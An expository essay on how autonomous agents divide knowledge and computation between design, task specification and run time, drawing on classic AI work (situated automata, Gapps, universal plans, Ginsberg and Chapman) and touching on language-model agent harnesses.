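# How knowledge and computation are divided between design, task specification and action in autonomous agents

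## What is fixed at design, given with the task and decided while acting?

An autonomous agent perceives its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Examples include thermostats, factory robots, driverless taxis and coding assistants built on large language models. Designers fix part of an agent's behaviour in advance, users specify what they want done, and the agent works out the rest from what it observes while acting. Researchers in artificial intelligence, control theory (the mathematics of steering physical systems) and planning (the computation of courses of action) have had to decide how much knowledge and computation to put at each of these stages. An agent with everything built in can be fast and need little computation to run, but be useless for any other job, while one with very little built in may not work out what to do in time.

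*Design time* covers everything people settle before an agent receives a particular task, including any training its developers run. *Task specification* means the goal, constraints and particulars that someone gives the finished agent for a task. *Run time* is the period in which the agent observes, computes and acts on that task. For example, the wheels, software and perhaps floor plan of an office delivery robot date from design time. "Take this coffee to room 214 and keep out of the workshop" specifies a task. At run time, the robot discovers that the lift is out of order and has to find another route.

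### Two textbook divisions

David Poole and Alan Mackworth divide the computation behind an agent differently in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Design-time computation is the work the designer does to build the agent. Offline computation is the work the agent does before it has to act. It may learn from data or compile background knowledge into a knowledge base, which means turning that knowledge into a form that is quicker to use later. Online computation is the work the agent does between observing the environment and acting in it.

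Poole and Mackworth illustrate the division with two extremes. One extreme includes thermostats and car-painting robots. Engineers may work hard to make a thermostat switch at exactly the right temperatures, but the thermostat itself computes almost nothing. A car-painting robot senses that a part is in position and runs through fixed movements. It would not detect that a different type of part had arrived, and engineers would have to reprogram or redesign it to make it sand instead of paint. The other extreme is an agent that can handle arbitrary environments and accept new tasks at run time. Insects adapt to complicated surroundings but cannot take on arbitrary tasks. Poole and Mackworth suggest that humans may be the only existing example, and that even humans need time to adjust to a new environment. They wrote this before the language-model agents of the 2020s, which accept a wide range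 of tasks in plain text, though hardly in arbitrary environments.

Designers can solve part of a problem through an agent's body as well as its software. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, describes "compass walkers", pairs of hinged legs that walk down a slope with no computation, provided someone has balanced them properly, so the problem of walking is solved before the first step. Other researchers built a walking machine taller than a room, with six or eight legs, which runs a planning algorithm to decide where to put each foot and so has to solve much of the problem again at every step.

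In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to do best by some performance measure, given its percepts (everything its sensors have delivered so far) and its built-in knowledge. They also require the agent to learn from what it perceives, and say it lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead. On this account, people do some of the computation when they design the agent, and the agent does more when it deliberates about its next action and when it learns, which changes how it will choose in future.

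Neither scheme has a separate category for the task. Poole and Mackworth, in the third edition of their book (2023), let goals arrive offline, online or both. Their delivery robot has standing goals of keeping the lab clean and not damaging itself or other objects, and people give it delivery goals at run time. The word "offline" also covers work done both before and after a task arrives. If the robot gets its delivery list in the evening and plans all night before it moves, the planning counts as offline because the robot does not have to act yet. Compiling a floor plan months earlier, when nobody had any delivery in mind, also counts as offline.

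In Russell and Norvig's example of an automated taxi, the task comes partly from the designer and partly from the passenger. The designer devises a general standard of success (a safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable trip), and the passenger gives the destination through a keyboard or microphone. Formally, the destination is then one more percept, alongside the camera images and the satellite position. This is mathematically sound, but a camera image bears on how to reach the destination, whereas the address changes what counts as having arrived. Treating both simply as percepts makes it hard to ask what an agent could have prepared before it received the address.

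The MIT lecture goes further and treats the whole task as fixed at design. The designer receives a description of the environment and a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world, and writes the best program for that pair. If the client later remembers that the robot should not vacuum the cat, the designer has to change the software, whereas the owner of a robot that accepted instructions could tell it directly.

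### When information arrives and when someone computes with it

Both schemes mix the time at which a piece of information becomes available with the time at which somebody or something computes with it. A little notation pulls these apart. Write *d* for design knowledge (whatever the makers put into the agent), *g* for the task specification and *o* for the observations to date. The agent's action *a* depends on all of them:

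*a* = *F*(*d*, *g*, *o*)

Here *F* stands for the whole calculation from the inputs *d*, *g* and *o* to an action, whoever carries it out. The inputs can be supplied one at a time. Supplying *d* produces a finished agent, ready to receive a task and observations. Supplying *g* as well produces a *policy* for that task, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may be in. Supplying *o* then produces a single action. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input, so that one agent can serve many tasks.

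These substitutions are made as information arrives, but they don't determine when the computation is done. The designers of the delivery robot could install a floor plan and let the robot search it afresh for every step, or they could compute every route before the robot leaves the factory. In a building with 50 rooms, a table that gives the next move for every destination and every position has 50 × 50 = 2,500 entries. If the robot waits until it hears the destination, it needs only 50 entries, one for each place it might be. If it also waits until it has located itself, it needs one. In both cases, the robot has to do the calculation while somebody is waiting for coffee.

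Computing before an input arrives means covering every value the input might take. This is easy with 2,500 entries. But if 20 of the building's doors can each be open or locked, the complete table grows by a factor of 2^20, to about 2.6 billion entries, nearly all of which the robot will never use.

*Preparation* is computation done before the information it will be used with arrives. *Deliberation* is computation an agent does at run time to choose its next action. The same computation can be both. For example, a robot that plans all night is deliberating about the deliveries it has already been assigned and preparing for whatever it will meet in the corridors the next morning.

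Designers can prepare for every value of an input without listing the values. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of their third edition, Poole and Mackworth give the example of a system that enrols students in courses. Its builders can define how passing a course depends on the grade before they enter any student's name, and the definition then applies to every student and every course. Similarly, a medical diagnosis program can acquire knowledge of how diseases and symptoms interact before it has any patients, and compile some of that knowledge for speed. Once it has a particular patient, it can reason faster by considering only that patient's symptoms. Good preparation covers the work that does not depend on the missing input, and the amount of such work varies enormously between problems.

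Poole and Mackworth point out that designers can simplify an agent's online computation by tuning its model to its particular goals, but that this is often impossible when the goals arrive only at run time. An agent typically has far more time before it has to act than between an observation and an action, so goals that arrive at run time tend to come when there is the least time to compute.

The inputs need not arrive in the order of the letters. A delivery robot may patrol all morning on its standing goals and observe much of the building before anyone asks it for coffee. Those observations come before the coffee task but during the patrol's run time, so the three stages are relative to a particular task.

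### States, actions, rewards and plans

The theory of decision processes defines these inputs more exactly. We can introduce it with Russell and Norvig's smallest example, a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B.

A *state* is one way the world could be, in as much detail as the problem needs. Here the vacuum cleaner is on A or B, and each square is clean or dirty, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Poole and Mackworth's thermostat has six states, because the device is off or heating and the room is cold, comfortable or hot. An *action* is something the agent can do. The vacuum cleaner can move left, move right, suck or do nothing.

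A *transition probability*, written P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. In the basic vacuum world, sucking always cleans the square, so every such probability is 0 or 1. If the suction failed one time in ten, the probability that sucking turns a dirty square into a clean one would be 0.9. A full set of transition probabilities is one kind of *world model*, which is any information that can be used to predict how actions affect the environment.

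People use a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to situations or actions, to specify what an agent should achieve. Russell and Norvig award one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total. *Planning* means using a world model to predict where actions lead and choose which to take before acting. If the machine starts on A and both squares are dirty, a planner with the right model chooses the sequence suck, right, suck.

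Russell and Norvig propose a policy that needs no planning at run time: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise go to the other square. With one point for each clean square at the end of each step, this policy earns 1,998 points from the start just described, and no other policy does better. But once both squares are clean, the machine moves back and forth until the run ends. Russell and Norvig then change the scoring rule to subtract a point for every move. The same program makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points, while one that stopped after cleaning both squares would end with 1,997.

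In this example, the layout of the squares and the effects of the actions belong to *d*, because Russell and Norvig assume that the designer has them from the start. The machine's position and the location of the dirt come in through *o*. The whole sequence of observations matters because a machine that detects only that square B is clean cannot determine whether A is clean. To stop at the right moment, the program has to remember where the machine has been.

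The scoring rule is harder to classify. If the designers know the penalty for moving when they build the machine, they can install the program that stops, and the machine doesn't need to contain anything about penalties. If the owner announces the penalty on delivery, the scoring rule belongs to *g*, and the designers must have included either a suitable program for each rule an owner might announce or something that can derive a program from a rule.

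### Where learning belongs

Training that developers run before the agent has any particular task belongs to design time. Poole and Mackworth would class much of it as offline computation, since they ask whether the designer or the agent does the computing. That question is hard to answer well for a neural network trained in a company's data centre, but it is usually clear whether the training came before the task.

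Learning in use happens at run time. The MIT lecture describes a robot sent to Mars. Its designers can build in the planet's gravity and a great deal about the vehicle, but they don't know the dust's coefficient of friction, so they leave it as a free parameter that the robot estimates from what happens when it drives. The lecturer sees no sharp line between this kind of learning and perception, since both draw information about the world from experience. People tend to say "perception" for what changes quickly, such as the robot's location, and "learning" for what lasts, such as how slippery the dust is.

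An agent can use knowledge it keeps from one task in the next. In *Knowledge and Acting*, Poole and Mackworth distinguish an agent's knowledge base, its long-term memory, from its belief state, a short-term record of its current surroundings. The agent can add to its knowledge base while acting. On its second drive, the robot has the friction estimate from the start, just as it had the value for gravity on the first, so the estimate plays the same role as design knowledge even though no designer supplied it.

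### A language-model agent in the same terms

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent built on a large language model as the model plus a *harness*, the software around the trained model that manages its context (the text or other material it receives at each call), tools and control loop. They divide the harness into six parts. An observation interface turns raw signals, such as terminal output or screenshots, into something the model can use. A context manager selects what the model receives. A control loop schedules steps, retries and stopping, and an action interface converts the model's output into commands. A store keeps histories and files, and a layer of checks runs tests, enforces permissions and undoes mistakes. In their scheme, the goal conditions a particular run and is not part of the agent. This comes closer than either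 textbook to treating task specification separately.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test without changing the library's public interface. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the harness code are fixed at design time, though both are used throughout the run. The request and its constraint make up the task specification. At run time the agent reads files, reasons in text, calls tools and runs the tests again. The model behaves differently when given different instructions, examples and documents, even though its weights stay the same, and Guo and colleagues remark that this reduces the need to train a separate policy for each environment. The model is in effect a goal-conditioned policy whose goals people write in ordinary language.

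An agent's design includes the interface between the model and the computer as well as the model's weights. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose developers redesigned this interface and substantially improved the system's results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, without changing the base model.

The boundaries are less clear here than in the vacuum world, partly because of standing instructions. A company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model writes a page of rules that the harness inserts before every conversation. That page is part of the agent's design from the customer's point of view, but to the firm that trained the model it looks like a task specification.

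A second problem is that the harness puts standing instructions, the user's request, tool descriptions, retrieved documents and the results of earlier actions into a single context. Parts of *d*, *g* and *o* therefore reach the model through the same channel, much as the taxi's destination arrived among its percepts, and the model has to tell them apart by their content and markings. It may mistake a sentence that a stranger planted in a web page for an instruction from the user.

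Developers also change where work is done from one version to the next. Guo and colleagues report that they increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the weights, where earlier systems relied on the harness to organise them, a shift that stays within design time. They also describe systems in which records of past runs are used to improve both the model and the harness, so what one agent learns at run time is built into its successor. How fast that happens depends on how often the developers update the system. If they updated it after every run, there would be little difference between design and learning in use.

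## Does an agent know what its designer knew?

The vacuum cleaner that stops once both squares are clean contains none of its designers' reasoning about the penalty for moving. Whether such a machine knows anything about penalties depends on what we mean by "know".

Stanley Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts two accounts of what it means for a machine to know a fact. On the usual view, the machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating it, or other sentences that imply it. On Rosenschein's alternative, knowledge is a relation between the machine's state and the state of its surroundings, which people analyse from outside using logic. He and Leslie Kaelbling developed this idea into *situated-automata theory*, which treats an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other's states.

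### Knowledge as correlation

*Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) gives the central definition in terms of a machine variable *x*, such as a register or the signal on a wire. In world state *s*, *x* carries the information that *p*, written K(*x*, *p*), if *p* is true in every possible world state in which *x* has the same value as it has in *s*.

A 1994 survey page titled *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* quotes a small example from Kaelbling. A designer gives a compiler (here, a program that turns a description into a circuit) three facts: whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining; whenever it is raining, the ground is wet; and wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If we add a sensor for sunshine, a suitable circuit is

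*w*′ = *r* or (*w* and not *s*)

where *r* is the rain bit, *s* is the sun bit, *w* is the previous output and *w*′ is the new one. This takes three logic gates and one bit of memory. If the output starts off, it can only come on when it rains and can only stay on while the sun stays in, so it carries the information that the ground is wet whenever it is on. The circuit contains no statement about rain, sun or ground.

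When the output is off, it doesn't carry the information that the ground is dry, because somebody may have used a hose. If a leaking pipe can set off the rain sensor, the output no longer carries the information that the ground is wet when the output is on, even though the circuit is the same. What a machine knows in this sense depends on what can happen around it, and therefore on whether its designer's assumptions about the environment are true.

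Rosenschein gives a general recipe in a paper included in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990). Let M turn a value into the condition it stands for, let S turn a condition that holds now into the strongest condition certain to hold one clock tick later, and let R turn a condition into the most specific value available to represent it. If a register holds *v* and the sensors deliver *u*, the next value of the register should be

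*f*(*u*, *v*) = R(S(M(*u*) and M(*v*)))

If the register is right at the start and the sensors are accurate, then by induction it will be right after every tick. Working out M, S and R afresh at each tick would require logical inference while the agent acts. Rosenschein's compiler, Ruler, does the inference at design time by searching for proofs of what will be true next, and produces a circuit that updates the register in a fixed time. A designer who stops the search early still gets a correct circuit, but it may carry less information.

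In another of his examples, a register holds a lower bound on Fred's age. Given the rule that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler can replace reasoning about Fred's right to vote with a test of whether the number is at least 18.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) calls this notion of knowledge "external". Designers use it to reason about a system, but the system's components cannot use it to answer questions. The wet-ground circuit has its designer's conclusion as a reliable correlation but lacks the premises, so nobody can query it to find out why the ground is wet.

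### From a goal to a circuit

Ruler produces the part of an agent that keeps track of the world, and a second compiler, Gapps, produces the part that chooses actions. Kaelbling (1988) introduced Gapps in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* because planning was often too slow for robots in a changing world. Both compilers build on Rex, a language for describing digital circuits that respond within a fixed time. Kaelbling used Gapps to write navigation programs for a mobile robot at the research institute SRI.

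A programmer gives Gapps a top-level goal and a set of *goal-reduction rules*. The basic goals are to perform an action now, to achieve a condition, and to maintain a condition that already holds. A rule replaces a goal with a more specific one, and any action that leads to the specific goal also leads to the original. The compiler applies the rules until it has a list of conditions, each paired with an action.

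One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3 and to avoid bothering people. If it cannot satisfy all three, it drops the last. In a simplified version, the robot has one output for movement and one for speech, and its rules reduce the goals to the following pairs. A dash means the goal leaves that output open.

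| Goal | Condition | Movement | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid crashing | Path is clear | Push | – |
| Avoid crashing | Always | Stay | – |
| Block in room 3 | Always | Push | – |
| Block in room 3 | Always | – | Ask for help |
| Avoid bothering people | Always | – | Silent |

To satisfy two goals together, the compiler combines every pair for one goal with every pair for the other and discards contradictions. The first two goals give 2 × 2 = 4 combinations. The compiler discards the one that tells the robot to both stay and push, which leaves:

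- if the path is clear, push, with speech left open
- if the path is clear, push and ask for help
- always, stay and ask for help.

Adding the third goal rules out both combinations in which the robot asks for help, so the program for all three goals is "if the path is clear, push silently". The compiler puts this program first and the program for the top two goals second. With the finished circuit, the robot pushes silently when the path is clear. When the path is blocked, its only option is to stay put and ask somebody to move the block. Once a person has moved the block out of its corner, the robot goes back to pushing.

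A single sensor bit now selects between two outputs. The programmer had to think about room 3, walls, people's dislike of interruptions and the order of priorities, but the circuit represents none of these separately. If the owner later decides that interrupting people is fine, the programmer has to change the goals and recompile.

Kaelbling proved the compiler correct only in the sense that whenever a condition in the compiled program is true, the action paired with it "leads to" the goal. But an action leads to a goal of achievement if it is merely consistent with the goal eventually coming true. A robot that stays still forever can pass this test at every step, since it could always start pushing later. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that the definition may seem too weak, and say that progress is difficult to define in a way that works for every domain.

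### Goals from inside and outside

The block-pushing robot's goals are *static goals*, which are statements that a designer builds the agent's behaviour to make true. Kaelbling and Rosenschein call attributing such a goal to the agent "somewhat superfluous", since the goal is really a specification. A *dynamic goal* can change while the agent runs.

They define dynamic goals in terms of information. Let N (for "Nirvana") be a fixed top-level goal. Then

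G(*x*, *p*) = K(*x*, *p* → N)

A variable *x* has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies N. Suppose an office robot's order register holds "coffee to 214", and delivering coffee to room 214 implies N in every possible world state where the register holds that value. The register then has the delivery as a goal. The theory accounts for subgoals in the same way: if the register also carries the information that some more specific condition implies the delivery, that condition is a goal too.

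By this definition, "deliver the coffee and flood the workshop" also counts as a goal, because it implies "deliver the coffee", which implies N. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that a contradiction always counts as a goal and say they are interested only in non-trivial goals, but that doesn't exclude this one, which isn't a contradiction. A designer could define N to exclude floods, but then delivering the coffee would no longer imply N by itself.

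A designer may find it easier to write the agent's action as a function *f*′(*g*, *i*) of its current goal *g* and its information *i* than as a function *f*(*i*) of its information alone. If the agent works out its current goal from *i* and its static goals *g*₀, then

*f*(*i*) = *f*′(extract(*i*, *g*₀), *i*)

Suppose a robot adopts the goal "charge" when its battery is below 20% and "patrol" otherwise. One module chooses the goal, and another drives to the charger or the next patrol point. Substituting the first module into the second gives "below 20%, drive to the charger; otherwise, drive to the next patrol point". The robot behaves identically, and no goal appears in the program. The two-module version is easier to write and change, but a single module can always produce the same behaviour.

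When a person supplies the goal, however, no function of the surroundings alone can produce the right behaviour for every order. Two robots in the same corridor with the same battery level and camera image should go different ways if one has an order for room 214 and the other for room 215. Kaelbling and Rosenschein keep their equation by treating an order as something the agent perceives. The robot has a static goal of following orders, with rules such as "if the order is to move, go to the destination it names". The information *i* then includes the task specification as well as observations of the surroundings, which accounts for the difference in behaviour.

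The designer has to foresee each type of order. A robot with rules for moving and stopping might go to a room nobody has sent it to, but it cannot obey "water the plants". Kaelbling and Rosenschein therefore suggest a second method, in which the agent keeps the goal-reduction rules and interprets them at run time. The interpreter can test each condition and follow only the branch that applies. A circuit can do this if the rules are fixed and never call themselves, and its depth equals the length of the longest chain of rules. Rules that call themselves need a depth limit or a search spread over several ticks. If the agent can acquire new rules, it needs general-purpose machinery for applying them.

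In this design, the agent contains some of what its designer knew, because the designer could not finish the reasoning without knowing the goal. Kaelbling later argued in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but sometimes preferable.

The theory also makes no allowance for occasional errors. If the robot's speech recogniser sometimes writes "214" when a person has said "240", the register never carries the information that someone ordered coffee for 214, even when someone did. Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a probabilistic version, but found that information no longer combines simply, because something very likely given the state of one component can be very unlikely given the states of the others as well. They had designers state probability bounds that would still hold when components were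 combined.

### The knowledge level and the designer's choice

The computer scientist Allen Newell also wanted to describe what machines know without describing their data structures. Engineers can describe the same computer as electrical circuits, as logic or as a program. Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program in *The Knowledge Level*, a lecture he published as a journal article in 1982. At this level, people describe an agent by its knowledge and goals and predict its behaviour by the principle of rationality, which is that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals.

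The two accounts disagree about information that a machine carries but does not use. Suppose a counter on the block-pushing robot's wheels has a value that is possible only if the block is already in room 3, but nothing connects the counter to the controller. By Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition, the counter carries the information that the block has arrived. But the robot keeps pushing, so an observer using Newell's principle would conclude that it doesn't know the block is there. Newell also held the hypothesis, which he had put forward with Herbert Simon, that any generally intelligent agent had to be a symbol system underneath, whereas the circuits from Ruler and Gapps contain no formulas.

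Newell's principle makes poor predictions about agents that lack the time to work out what their knowledge implies. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, gives the example of a person playing speed chess against a strong program whose specifications they know. The person has all the information needed to maximise their chance of winning but cannot do the calculation in time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had proposed asking which program does best on the available hardware, rather than which action is best, an idea Russell later developed as bounded optimality. Tash objects that this only shifts the computation to the designer, since choosing the best speed-chess program can be as hard as finding the best strategy.

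An agent could include a controller that decides which calculations are worth doing. Tash uses an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which a gambler has to bet on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. The controller compares the work of multiplying with the likely loss from guessing wrong. It would save nothing if it did the multiplications itself, so it needs a simplified description of the problem. Either a designer has to choose the simplification or a further controller does, and that controller would face the same difficulty.

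Tash concludes that rationality is a property of the relation between an agent and a designer. The agent runs a procedure, and the designer judges whether that procedure does better than the alternatives. This fits the block-pushing robot well, because its circuit never compares asking for help with any alternative. For agents that deliberate, Tash treats "designer" and "agent" as roles that two parts of one machine can play. The controller is the designer of the calculations below it, so some of the design can happen while the machine is running.

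### The price of a conclusion

Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that knowledge as correlation satisfies a standard logic called S5, even if the machine stores no formulas. In this logic, knowledge is closed under deduction, so if a variable carries the information that *p* and that *p* implies *q*, it also carries the information that *q*.

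This makes machines look far too clever. Suppose a register holds the product of two enormous prime numbers. The smaller factor is the same in every world state where the register holds that number, so the register carries the information of what the factor is. But finding the factor could take more computation than anyone can perform.

In a puzzle from Newell's lecture, the work needed to find the answer depends on how one represents the same facts. The problem is whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after removing two opposite corners of a chessboard. Trying every arrangement is hopeless. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Similarly, Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates learning that changes what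 a system knows from learning that only makes it more efficient. A knowledge-level description leaves out the second kind.

Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, replies that closure is harmless for a machine that responds to its inputs without manipulating formulas. The machine "satisfies the logic, but doesn't use it", so the observer makes any long chain of deductions. Seel anticipates the objection that this is cheating, because the problem was supposed to be about people, who plainly fail to draw many conclusions that follow from what they know. He defends the account as an achievement for machines but agrees that people are the real problem, which he hopes formal theories of social life will deal with.

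Seel is right that a simple circuit has no deductions to get wrong. But if the smaller prime factor has to control a motor, somebody must build a circuit that computes the factor from the product, and the difficulty lies there. Rosenschein makes a related point about translating information from one register's format into another's. On a finite machine, a circuit two layers deep can compute any such function, so in principle the delay is always constant. But the number of gates may grow exponentially, and he calls the constant-time result "merely academic" when it does.

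Suppose an agent has to act on whether an odd number of its 40 sensor bits are on. A circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding an OR gate needs an AND gate for every odd pattern, which is 2^39, or about 550 billion. A tree of 39 two-input XOR gates gives the same answer but is six layers deep. The outputs of the two circuits carry exactly the same information, so the definition of K does not distinguish between them, even though the first would be far harder to build.

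The reply therefore works for conclusions that affect what the agent does, since reaching them takes hardware, time or work by the compiler. K is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether an agent's sensors and memory carry the information that a task requires. If they do not, no further computation on them will supply it.

### Planning returns at run time

Kaelbling and Rosenschein show that Gapps can do some planning in advance by working backwards from a goal. In a world of three blocks, they give it the goal of having block *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* before a clock that starts at 0 reaches 2. The compiler returns five condition–action pairs, with no action for arrangements that would take more than two moves. These pairs are a small, incomplete version of what Marcel Schoppers called a *universal plan*, a stored policy that gives an immediately executable action for every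 possible situation. Kaelbling had already judged Schoppers's plans too large for practical use, and Matthew Ginsberg soon objected to the size of universal plans in general.

When there are too many situations to plan for in advance, Kaelbling and Rosenschein run a planner alongside the circuit. At every tick, the planner outputs either a plan or a signal that it has no answer yet. It also monitors the conditions its plan depends on and starts again if one of them fails. A robot that has to reach a room by a certain time takes the first step of the plan if there is one. If there isn't and time is running out, it drives toward the room. Otherwise it stays still. In the worst case, the planner never produces a plan, and the robot has to rely on its reflexes.

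They classify the planner as a perceptual process, which "perceives" that the world is in a state where a certain sequence of actions would achieve the goal. This fits awkwardly with their definition of information. If the planner uses only a map and a position that the robot already holds, then before planning starts, the robot's state as a whole already carries the information that the route would work. The planner moves that information to where it can control the wheels. The robot may have to stay still in the corridor while the planner runs.

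## Can every response be worked out in advance?

A robot that already had a response to every situation would never have to wait while its planner runs. Marcel Schoppers (1987) proposed a way to build one in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*. He observed that until then people had produced reactive robot behaviour only by programming it by hand. His planner produced it automatically from a description of what each action requires and what it changes.

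### A reaction for every situation

A conventional planner takes a starting state and a goal and returns a sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner takes only the goal. It has no particular starting state or course of events to plan for, so it has to specify how the robot should react to whatever situation arises.

Suppose a robot can move lettered blocks one at a time, and the goal is to have block A on block B. One universal plan is:

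- if A is on B, do nothing
- otherwise, if anything is on A, move the top block of that stack to the table
- otherwise, if anything is on B, move the top block of that stack to the table
- otherwise, put A on B.

In Schoppers's example, a baby wanders among the blocks, knocking them down or carrying them off. A robot partway through a fixed sequence would have to notice that its plan no longer matched what was on the table and plan again, whereas a robot with the four rules looks at the table and applies them. Nine blocks can be arranged on a table in 4,596,553 ways, and the rules work in all of them.

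Schoppers describes a universal plan as a compact representation of every conventional plan for a goal. The environment's behaviour determines which part of the plan the robot carries out. Given the design knowledge *d* and the goal *g*, the planner stores an action for every observation *o*, so a new goal requires a new plan.

His dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), made it easier to build plans for new goals out of old ones. He could combine plans for different goals without rewriting them by limiting the situations in which each subplan could run. The program that executed the plans could also search for an action before any planning had been done. The resulting action might be "both too late and seriously wrong", and the planner added rules that steered the robot away from such mistakes.

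### Counting the plans

Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that agents could not, in general, store universal plans, even if working them out took no effort. He counted any function from situations to immediately executable actions as a universal plan, which rules out "stop and think" as a response.

Suppose an agent has *n* sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and *a* actuators, each on or off. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur, which gives 2^*n* situations, and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. In each situation there are 2^*a* ways to set the actuators, so the number of universal plans is

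(2^*a*)^(2^*n*)

An agent with two binary sensors and one binary actuator has 2^4 = 16 possible plans, but with five sensors it has 2^32, or more than four billion.

Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could implement them. Each gate has two inputs and one output. Two inputs have four possible combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate and 16^*g* ways to choose the types of *g* gates. The gates have 2*g* inputs between them and the actuators have *a* more. Each of these 2*g* + *a* inputs can come from any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. There are therefore at most

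16^*g* (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*)

circuits with *g* gates. A circuit implements only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit of that size.

For one actuator, taking logarithms to base 2 shows that there can be enough circuits only if

4*g* + (2*g* + 1) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ 2^*n*

With 20 sensors, the right-hand side is 1,048,576 and *g* has to be about 31,000. With 40 sensors, *g* has to be about 15.3 billion, which is nearly 500,000 times as many gates for twice as many sensors.

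These figures apply to almost all plans. The formula requires about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, and fewer than one plan in 2^572,000 has a circuit with 15,000 gates or fewer. Ginsberg says the number of gates is on the order of 2^*n*, which is somewhat too high, since 31,000 is about a thirty-fourth of 2^20. But each extra sensor still nearly doubles the number of gates.

Ginsberg argues that an agent would still need an exponential number of gates if its actions only had to be approximately right, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6. His reason is that even a circuit that only decides whether to act at all, which is the case of one actuator, needs exponentially many.

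He also uses Schoppers's example of a baby against him. Suppose you are stacking two blocks, and the baby moves the first every time you go to fetch the second. You might carry both blocks at once, put the second one down first and hope, or lock the baby in the bathroom. Even in this tiny problem, the right response depends on much more than the positions of the blocks. It also depends on where the baby is and on whose it is, since people can discipline their own babies more effectively than other people's.

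Ginsberg's conclusion is narrower than his subtitle, *An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, suggests. He accepts that designers may be able to plan for every reasonably likely contingency, and he accepts approximate stored plans for activities such as walking or playing a video game. He objects to relying on them for tasks where the agent should be able to do better by thinking longer. Nils Nilsson had proposed that one of the stored responses could be "plan". Ginsberg agrees that this avoids the problem, but says that the stored part is then only a way to compress plans the agent already has.

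A design can also hide the problem in its sensors. If a sensor reported "take action 1 now", the circuit that selects the action would be trivial. Ginsberg points out that Rosenschein and Kaelbling's architecture permits this, because its perception component may do arbitrary computation before passing anything to the action component.

He acknowledges that his counting argument might seem to rule out planning as well, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He answers that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that machines could presumably imitate them. But the count applies to programs too. There are at most 2^*L* programs that are *L* bits long, so short programs can compute only a small fraction of these functions, however long they run. For a typical function from situations to actions, working out the answers at run time is as infeasible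 as storing them. The counting argument therefore gives a reason to prefer planners only if the functions that agents need are atypical in a way that planners can exploit and stored plans can't.

### The fruitcake problem

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the functions agents need are not typical. He said the same counting argument would show that the work needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels in seeing and with the number of records in business data processing. People do both, because neither task is an arbitrary function of its inputs. As an extreme example, testing whether an odd number of 40 sensor bits are on takes only 39 gates, while a typical function of 40 bits needs about 15.3 billion.

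Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! = 362,880 situations to cover. Nilsson wrote a universal plan for it, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg thought it "hardly surprising" that a plan was possible with such sensors.

Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which solves the slightly more general problem of copying whatever stack of blocks is furthest to the right. Its control circuit has 152 gates and receives information from a simulated visual system with five markers, each pointing to a place in the image. The circuit can walk a marker a given distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, move it onto another marker, or drop it on a block with a particular letter. It receives information only about the marked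 places.

To find the stack it should copy, Blockhead drops a marker on any block and moves it down until it reaches the table, then back up one block. It then jumps the marker to the right until it can jump no further. The marker is now on the bottom block of the rightmost stack. Blockhead reads the letter on that block and drops a second marker on a block with the same letter that it can use for the copy. It moves a third marker up from there to the top of the pile. Blockhead moves the top block to the table and repeats this until the block it wants is clear. Then it adds the block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one and starts on the next letter. It stops when the first marker is over empty space.

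Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which by his count have about 10^56 configurations, and says it acts correctly in all of them. The circuit can be so small because most differences between configurations don't matter. To dig out a block, the robot only has to detect that something is on top of it, not identify what.

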